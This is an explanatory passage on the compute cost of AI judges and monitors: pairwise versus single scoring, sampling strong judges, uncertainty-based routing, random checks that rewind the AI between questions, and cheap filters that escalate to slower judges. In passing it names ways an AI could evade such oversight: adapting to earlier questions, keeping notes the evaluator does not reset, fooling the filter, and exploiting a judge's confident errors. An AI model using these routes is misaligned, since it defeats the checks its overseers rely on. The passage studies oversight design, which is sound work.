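Comparing answers in pairs takes more computation than scoring them one at a time. Eight answers to a question need eight scores but form 28 pairs, and 16 answers form 120 pairs. On the same hardware, Liu and colleagues' training took roughly six times as long with pairwise judging. A full run would have lasted about a month, and they did not attempt larger pairwise experiments.

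The table shows what a more thorough judge would add to their setup, assuming it writes 20 times as many tokens and its cost rises in proportion.

| Judge | Share of answers judged | GPUs for judging | Total compared with training alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in the experiment | 100% | 32 | 2 times |
| 20 times longer | 100% | 640 | 21 times |
| 20 times longer | 10% | 64 | 3 times |
| 20 times longer | 1% | 6.4 | 1.2 times |

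So judging a 1% sample with the longer judge would take less computing power than judging everything with the ordinary one. But if developers ignore the other 99% of answers, the model learns from a hundredth as many answers, though its incentives stay the same. If a judge that uses less computing power scores them, most of the model's rewards will come from that judge and be affected by its mistakes.

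Developers can get more from a limited number of compute-intensive judgements by choosing where to use them. In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) combined DeepSeek's R1 with a fast judge that writes no reasoning. The fast judge estimated how unfamiliar each pair of answers was, and R1 judged the most unfamiliar pairs. The table gives results on RM-Bench, a benchmark on which the fast judge does poorly.

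| Pairs that R1 judged | Accuracy | Time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.0% | 518 seconds |
| 44%, chosen at random | 77.1% | 2,615 seconds |
| 44%, the most unfamiliar | 81.9% | 3,007 seconds |
| All | 88.1% | 5,642 seconds |

Using R1 for a random 44% of pairs gave 45% of the possible improvement, while using it for the most unfamiliar 44% gave 69%. The benefit was smaller when Xu and colleagues trained a model on the verdicts. A model trained with the fast judge alone won 28.1% of its comparisons on a benchmark of difficult requests. Using R1 for the most unfamiliar 18% of pairs raised this to 29.8%, compared with 28.5% when a similar share was chosen at random. The method also depends on the fast judge being uncertain when it might be wrong, and training can push a model towards answers that the fast judge confidently overrates.

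Random checks can be enough when no single mistake decides the result. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) studies long computations that depend on many small judgements, such as working out which laws a company broke from hundreds of pages of records. Suppose the result would stay the same even if 1% of the judgements were wrong. If an AI reports a wrong result, more than 1% of its judgements must be wrong, and 300 random checks will find at least one of these errors 95% of the time. The number of checks needed doesn't grow with the length of the computation. In a demonstration with up to 67 million image classifications, the evaluator typically needed about 76 checks.

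The AI must not be able to use the questions it has already heard to adjust its answers. Guan, Kalai and their co-authors therefore have the evaluator return the AI to a saved state before each question, so it has no memory of the others. This works only if the AI can't store notes anywhere the evaluator doesn't also reset.

Sampling gives little protection against rare faults. If one answer in a million is disastrous, a 1% sample has a 1% chance of including it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* suggests having a filter that uses little compute check every answer and pass suspicious ones to slower, more accurate judges. If the filter passes on 2% of answers, a judge with a compute ratio of 20 adds only 40% to the compute used to write them all. The critic of bootstrapping feared that a sufficiently capable AI would find the filter too easy to fool, and the developer agreed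 that this was a danger to watch for. A disastrous answer that the filter misses never reaches the slower judges, so their extra thinking time can't help.
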